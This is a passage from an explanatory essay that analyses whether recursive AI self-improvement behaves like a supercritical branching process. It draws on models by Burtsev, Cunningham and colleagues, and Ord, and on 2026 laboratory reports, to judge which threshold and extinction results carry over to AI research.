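| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

Burtsev warns that these are not forecasts. He chose the 24 years without feedback to match a survey in which the median expert expected AGI in 2050. No one has directly measured the recursive gain, the hardening or the rise in χ, so he picked values that produce different kinds of behaviour.

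The threshold has a limited effect in these scenarios. With a = 0.5, R_AI stays well below one, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years. With a = 3, R_AI is above one only while x is between about 0.11 and 0.30. At the peak, x grows by roughly 0.04 units per year, and a small lead would take more than a century to double. Most of the time saved in that scenario therefore comes from the accumulated boost to productivity rather than the brief period above one.

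In the rapid scenario, the time from AGI to ASI is shorter than the half-year delay, so the entire boost to research during that time comes from AI systems that were below the AGI threshold.

Burtsev also models several laboratories that learn from one another. Growth then depends on whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix is above one, as in a branching process with several types, so the network can be above the threshold even when each laboratory on its own is below it. In his "open ecosystem", three laboratories share improvements freely and get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, even though their research effort is 20% below the reference level. Three closed laboratories at the reference level take 6.1 years. A "global competition" scenario, with 20% more effort than the reference level but slower and weaker exchange, reaches AGI first and then takes about 4.5 years to reach ASI. Burtsev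 made up these parameters too, and the scenarios differ in their delays as well as their openness, so they cannot show whether openness speeds up AI in practice.

### An elasticity above one

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a threshold from the economics of innovation. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same capability. They ask how the rate of improvement, dA/dt, responds when A rises. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. An elasticity of 0.5 here means a 1% rise in A speeds up improvement by 0.5%.

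A affects its own improvement in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones harder or easier to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements, and the authors call this the core feedback loop. Its strength is the product of two elasticities, one for each step. Adding the two effects gives the total elasticity E:

E = direct effect of A + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on improvement)

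If E is above one, the growth *rate* of A rises as A grows, even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*. If E is exactly one, growth is exponential, and if E is below one, A still grows but its percentage growth rate falls. Suppose that A starts out growing at 10% per year:

| Total elasticity E | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate once A is 16 times as large |
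|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |

The threshold at an elasticity E of one is different from the threshold at m = 1. A branching process with m above one grows on average by a constant percentage each generation, so its elasticity is exactly one, however large m is. Algorithms with E below one keep improving, whereas a population with m below one shrinks on average.

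Burtsev's threshold is closely related to this one. If we ignore his delay and let A be e^x, his equation gives

E = 1 + χa − σ

so E is above one exactly when R_AI is. In the example with χa = 1.5 and σ = 2, R_AI is 0.75 and E is 0.5. Burtsev's reproduction number therefore also marks the point where the growth rate starts to rise, and it is not the average number of improvements that follow from one improvement.

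E can change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that later stall. Suppose training needs two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the improved process eventually needs no computing power, overall efficiency at most doubles. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgment can similarly weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because automated researchers can run out of easy improvements too. If economic growth also pays for more computing power and data, the model has several growing quantities, and a largest eigenvalue replaces E.

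### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

To estimate whether AI development is above the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They rearrange the condition into a product of three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of ln A > 1

They set the first factor to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, because the index rises by 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the product to exceed one, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so an AI model that scores one point higher would have to make research about 15% more productive.

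The actual figure comes from comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not clearly show that AI benefited engineers. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that AI multiplied their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over those 16 points to average the required rate.

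The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They compared their output using another model, Claude Mythos Preview, with what they would have produced without AI. The company expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Research also depends on computing power for experiments, not just on people's output on their own tasks. Both points suggest that 9% is too high as an average.

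However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate of algorithmic progress of tenfold per year instead of threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%. The estimate of 9% would then be high enough. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and the calibration does not include this growth.

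In a note for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, two of the economists describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which quantities to measure than for deciding whether AI has crossed the threshold.

### Ord's generation time

Economists often write the growth of AI capability as

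dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant. If r is above one, A reaches infinity at a finite time. With k = 1, r = 2 and A = 1 at the start, for example, this happens at time 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. Nobody has to believe that a real quantity will become infinite, since the infinity only marks a time by which the equation must have stopped being accurate.

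In practice, AI has to be trained or modified before it can help to build a better one. Ord therefore lets A grow in steps:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

Here n counts the trips around the feedback loop and f(A) is the improvement from one trip. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow far faster than exponentially, but each is finite. Even if trips get shorter, as long as each takes at least some fixed minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A cannot reach infinity by then, whatever f is.

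Ord calls the length of a trip the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions. He notes that in those fields each individual produces a random whole number of new ones. His own model tracks a single number, the system's capability, instead of individuals, and f determines its next value exactly.

He proves that A grows to infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

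1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements add up to an infinite total.

Both hold if each trip adds just 1 to A and takes 10% less time than the last, as in the earlier example where infinitely many generations fit into ten years. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. A then never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the factor by which each trip multiplies it.

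Ord illustrates the first case with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling computer speeds, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. All the doublings together take four years.

Real generation times probably have a minimum. Some feedback loops, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, take seconds, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing new chip-making equipment can take decades. Suppose each trip around the loop improves A by 25%. With one trip per year, A grows by 25% per year, and with one trip per month it grows almost 15-fold per year. The growth rate rises while the generation time falls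 from a year to a month. Once the generation time stops falling, A grows exponentially at the higher rate until it approaches some other limit.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, and Ord thinks this is the more likely outcome. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising but capability would still be finite at every date.

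Whether A reaches infinity depends on the entire future course of the improvements and generation times, which limits what we can infer about the distant future from an elasticity measured today. Ord regards an elasticity above one over some range as evidence for an explosion, but it cannot confirm one, and an elasticity below one cannot rule one out. Cunningham and colleagues make a more limited claim, since their condition concerns acceleration at the present level of technology and they expect the elasticities to change.

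Ord does not conclude that slower kinds of growth are safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, a decade of progress would take a year.

### What the laboratories reported in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the companies use their computing power. It also published its own current figures. Based on ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work.

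A larger share does not necessarily speed up research proportionally. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic believes the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report found that AI had made research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Using a factor of two instead of four in the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues lowers the estimate from 9% to about 4% per index point.

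Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview in which the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that AI now helps the laboratory's researchers design models, generate training data and find errors in the next system. Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process runs without people.

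The two statements could both be true, since AI can contribute a great deal to a new model without making overall progress faster. More computing power can also raise capability, and the October report attributed one model's above-trend result to this and to organisational investment. Kavukcuoglu also credited self-improvement with a faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the gaps between their releases do not measure a generation time. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

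## Which branching-process results hold for AI improving AI

A theorem about branching processes applies to AI research only as far as AI research meets the theorem's assumptions. Formulas for averages require only that each improvement leads to m further improvements on average, however many others there are. Formulas for the chance of extinction also require that improvements can be counted separately and that they succeed or fail independently. Predictions about the distant future require an offspring distribution that never changes.

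In this section, an individual is one improvement to AI that developers put to use. Its offspring are the further improvements that would not have happened without it. For example, a faster way to train models might free computing power for experiments that produce two more improvements, or none.

### The threshold for small gains

A small gain grows if each improvement leads to more than one other on average, and fades if it leads to fewer. This result assumes that m stays roughly constant over the generations that follow the gain, which is reasonable for a small gain over a few generations but not for a long period in which research changes completely. The threshold at one therefore holds locally, as do the related thresholds for R_AI and for elasticities. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of self-improving AI, notes that an AI getting better at improving AI over a few generations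 does not necessarily lead to sustained acceleration.

The public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine allow a direct search for amplification, in which gains feed on themselves because better agents make better edits. The program keeps an archive of coding agents, AI systems that write software. At each step it picks an agent from the archive, usually shows it a task it failed, has it rewrite its own code and tests the result. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) analysed the logs and found no sign of amplification. On SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, the average gain per edit fell by 2.1 percentage points every ten generations.

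The best score in the archive still climbed to 50%. Rong He simulated the same process with edits that do as much harm as good on average, and the median best score was 51%. The program picks high-scoring agents more often, which alone could explain the rise. In a run where every working agent replaced its parent, the score started at 20% and never passed 23.3% in 80 attempts. A rising best score is therefore poor evidence that the process is above the threshold. But the program changes only the agents' code, so these results may not apply to laboratories that also retrain the model.

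### Large effects below the threshold

If m is below one and roughly steady, each improvement made without help from earlier ones leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) improvements in total, including itself. Suppose people make 100 such improvements a year. If each improvement leads directly to an average of half an improvement more (m = 0.5), the yearly total settles at 200. With m = 0.9, it settles at 1,000.

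AI research meets the condition for this formula about as well as it meets the one for the threshold, and the improvements again need not be independent, because the formula concerns an average. A laboratory could therefore double its pace with AI and still have a mean far below one. The formula is only a rough guide to progress, though, because it counts all improvements as equally valuable.

### Linked laboratories

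Suppose that each improvement at laboratory A leads, on average, to 0.7 more at A and 0.5 at laboratory B, and that each improvement at B leads to 0.7 more at B and 0.4 at A. These are the numbers from the earlier example with two types of individual, so the largest eigenvalue is about 1.15. The two laboratories together are therefore above the threshold of one, although each would be below it alone.

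This result requires improvements to spread between laboratories at a steady rate. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a leading company may be able to keep its innovations from spreading, because they are secret, rely on its own data or suit only its own combination of models and hardware. If secrecy halves both transfers in the example, the eigenvalue falls to

0.7 + √(0.25 × 0.2) = 0.92

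and the pair drops below the threshold. With 0.7 inside each laboratory, equal transfers in both directions would have to exceed 0.3 to keep it above. The joint threshold holds locally, but a laboratory that counts only its own improvements cannot tell which side of it the industry is on.

### The limit set by generation time

If m is fixed, a population's exponential growth rate cannot exceed ln m divided by the generation time. This limit depends on a delay between generations. AI research has such a delay because an improvement has to become part of a working system before it can help with the next one.

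Suppose a development cycle takes six months, four for writing code and two for training and testing. An AI that wrote all the code instantly would cut the cycle to two months, and no further improvement in coding could shorten it. If m stays at 1.25, growth would rise from 1.25² = 1.56-fold a year to at most 1.25⁶ = 3.8-fold. Growth could be faster if m also rose, but it would still not be instantaneous.

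A published doubling time does not determine the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord compares a loop that doubles its input in one second with one that quadruples it in two. Both have a doubling time of one second, but the second loop's generation time is twice as long. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. The faster doubling could come from shorter cycles, bigger gains per cycle or more computing power.

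### What it means for a line to die out

An AI improvement stays in the code after it has stopped leading to others, whereas nobody bears a surname once it has died out. AI capability therefore resembles a line's total progeny more than the size of its latest generation. In the running example, even a line that dies out leaves an average of four improvements, counting the founder.

When a line of AI improvements dies out, it stops making research faster, but the speedups already gained remain. For example, a new coding tool might make research 10% faster and so help researchers find a second tool that adds another 10%. If the second tool leads to no others, the line has died out, but research is still 21% faster than it was before the first. Progress may slow again if the remaining problems get harder, even though researchers keep the tools and the knowledge.

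Extinction is permanent in a Galton–Watson process, but it need not be in AI research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. An idea that gains little in small experiments can therefore become valuable with more computing power, and researchers can then return to it.

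### When the chance of extinction matters

The extinction probability is useful when progress depends on a few separate discoveries, each of which can fail to produce any others. Some of the history of AI fits this description. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in the efficiency of training language models by 2023. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and dividing computing power better between model size and training data accounts for another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. Most of the other changes they tested gained less than a factor of two each.

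These figures depend on extrapolating from small models, and they do not show how often a promising discovery fails, since the two big changes are on the list because they succeeded. To estimate an extinction probability, we would also need data on the ideas that looked equally good at the time and led to nothing.

Anthropic agrees that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, but argues that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. When hundreds of small efforts run in parallel, a dead end in one of them hardly matters. People also keep supplying ideas, which has the same effect as immigration. If one idea arrives per generation and each has a 50% chance of starting a lasting line, the wait for the first success averages two generations.

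In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked in parallel on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings, while people chose the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so a large gain in one setting may lead to few further improvements, or offspring, in the next.

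### Five improvements and one obstacle

Suppose a laboratory makes an improvement whose descendants follow the running example, so its line dies out with probability 0.5. If the laboratory starts five such lines and they are independent, all five die out with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03.

Now suppose the five lines may share an obstacle, such as needing more computing power than the laboratory can get or more checking than its staff can do. If the obstacle is present, every line dies out. Otherwise, each line has its own independent chance of dying out, which we choose so that a single line's overall chance is still one half.

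| Chance of the shared obstacle | One line fizzles | All five fizzle | All twenty fizzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the outcome depends only on the shared obstacle, so all five lines fail exactly as often as a single line. Even a 10% chance of a shared obstacle makes the failure of all five almost four times as likely as under independence. With that chance, starting twenty lines instead of five barely helps. The laboratory would gain more from finding out whether the obstacle exists, or from starting a line that it would not affect.

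Someone who sees only single lines cannot tell these rows apart, because the first column of results is the same in every row. To tell them apart, we would have to observe several groups of lines and see how often all the lines in a group fail together.

Shared obstacles are likely when copies of one model do the research. Early in one run, the Darwin Gödel Machine diagnosed three different failures, across two software projects and two agents, and each time proposed letting the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. If that proposal had been bad, all three attempts would have suffered. Anthropic expects another shared obstacle if people cannot review code as quickly as AI writes it.

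### Unlimited growth and exact formulas

A surviving supercritical line grows without limit because its offspring distribution never changes, but in AI research the distribution can change quickly. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) tested a method that predicts the effect of a change to a coding agent before making it. With this method, 45% of new agents in the median run were good enough for a full evaluation, compared with 5% without it.

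The offspring distribution can also get worse. On SWE-bench, when the original agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did all the editing, the share of attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. When agents edited themselves, the share rose from 43% to 55%. Rong He points out that because the share cannot pass 100%, going from 43% to the maximum would multiply the number of working agents per attempt by only 2.3.

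Other gains have similar ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level computing routine that already runs at 50% efficiency and can therefore improve by a factor of two at most. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, capability cannot rise above 10,000, however good the algorithms become. Any feedback loop that improves only A would stall until somebody supplied more training compute.

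In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris (2026) gives each program its own probabilities of designing various successors. A program may have little in common with its immediate successor. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants. Without further assumptions, average fitness can fall to zero. A line's long-term success depends on the geometric average of its growth factors, much as the average of log m determines survival when conditions vary. An m above one today therefore does not guarantee unlimited growth at a constant rate.

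The exact formulas for extinction and total progeny fail mainly because improvements interact. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested one by one, efficiency rose 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if the individual gains had multiplied. On a logarithmic scale, the combined gain was only two thirds of what multiplication would have given.

Lines also mix, so they are not independent, as the formula q^k assumes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a program that crosses separate lines of coding agents. One agent can draw on two lines, and an idea from a line that would otherwise have ended can survive in another. Researchers in laboratories also constantly copy ideas from one project to another. Kenneth Harris leaves out communication between AIs and lists this as a limitation.

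The table lists the verdicts.

| Result | Condition | Does AI research meet it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small gain grows if m is above one | m stays steady | For small gains over a few generations | Holds locally |
| Each outside improvement leads to 1/(1 − m) in total | m is steady and below one | Roughly, over a short period | Holds locally |
| Linked laboratories share a threshold | Improvements spread at a steady rate | Depends on how much laboratories keep secret | Holds locally |
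| Generation time limits growth | Each trip round the loop takes time | Yes | Holds while m stays the same |
| A line dies out with probability q | Separate discoveries with known chances of leading nowhere | Sometimes, for a few major ideas | Holds under conditions |
| All k lines die out with probability q^k | Independent lines | Rarely | Misleading if lines share obstacles |
| Extinction is permanent | No revival of old ideas | No | Does not hold |
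| Surviving lines grow without limit | Fixed offspring distribution and no ceiling | No | Does not hold |
| Exact formulas for total progeny | Independence and a known distribution | No | Does not hold |

### The case for the model and the case against it

The best argument for thinking in terms of m is Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago pile. The neutron level had levelled off after every earlier step, so someone watching only that level might have expected it to level off after the last one too. Fermi knew it would not, because he understood how many neutrons each neutron would produce. For AI research, Burtsev similarly recommends asking whether each gain in research capability is becoming more effective at producing the next. Just above the threshold, a small lead grows so slowly that a graph of total progress may not show the change for a long time.

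A branching process also allows for bad luck, which the models in the previous section leave out. A line of improvements can die out even when the mean number of offspring is above one, which matters to a laboratory whose plans depend on one or two risky ideas.

The strongest objection is that the useful part of the model, the threshold at one, also appears in many other feedback loops, including a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Burtsev and Cunningham et al. both derive their thresholds without random offspring. A branching process adds formulas for the effects of chance, but these assume separate, independent individuals, which AI research mostly lacks. Fermi could calculate k in advance because physicists understood uranium, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that nobody had a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve an AI. Researchers also look for ways around obstacles,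 so m changes in response to the events we would use to estimate it.

This objection is a convincing reason not to use the model to forecast. Nobody can put a believable number on q for AI research, and calculating q^k could make a laboratory far too confident that one of its projects will succeed. The objection is weaker against using the model to decide what to measure. The warning about bad luck also still holds, since a few risky discoveries can all fail even if we can't calculate the exact probability.

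### Questions for a claim that AI research has gone critical

Anyone who says that AI research has "gone critical" should be able to answer four questions:

1. What is the individual?
2. What did they count?
3. Over which generations did they count it?
4. How uncertain is the result?

An individual in the branching process could be an improvement, an AI agent, a model or a whole laboratory, and this choice determines what can count as offspring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the individuals are agents, and 49% of self-edits on SWE-bench produced a working agent. The program can choose the same parent many times, so the mean number of offspring per agent need not be 0.49. The researchers' budget sets the number of attempts, so the number of offspring cannot show whether agents would multiply without that limit.

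If the claim rests on a score instead of a count, the choice of scale matters. If a chess program gains 100 Elo points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of 1.78 each year. Ord uses chess to show that the same progress can look linear or exponential. The score may also measure too narrow a set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could get rapidly better at optimising algorithms without a similar acceleration in the wider skills that matter to the economy.

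The number of generations observed matters because a few successful improvements are weak evidence about m, the mean number of offspring. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, so any record of research led by AI is still short. A fair record must also include improvements that led to no others. Laboratories have less reason to describe these, and leaving them out overestimates m.

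Even a complete record may leave a wide margin of error. If it covers only ten improvements and the variance matches the running example, an estimated mean of 1.5 has a range of about 0.98 to 2.02, which includes values below one. The true uncertainty would probably be larger if the ten improvements shared computing power or ideas.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in Google DeepMind's gains. The remark may well be true, but we can't answer any of the four questions from it, because self-improvement can be a major factor whether the mean number of offspring is below or above one.

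*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate, in work commissioned by Anthropic, that the company made two years' worth of progress on benchmarks in one year. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". The estimate covers benchmark scores over a single year and does not count improvements or their offspring. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

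Taken at face value, these figures are compatible with a process well below the threshold. If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and everything else accounts for the remaining 1.2 of the new pace. If AI's whole contribution came from earlier improvements leading to new ones, and the pace had settled, then 1.2/(1 − m) = 2 and m is 0.4. The same figures could also come from the early stage of a process with m above one. To distinguish the two, METR would need to know whether the improvements AI helped make that year each produced, on average, more than one further improvement.
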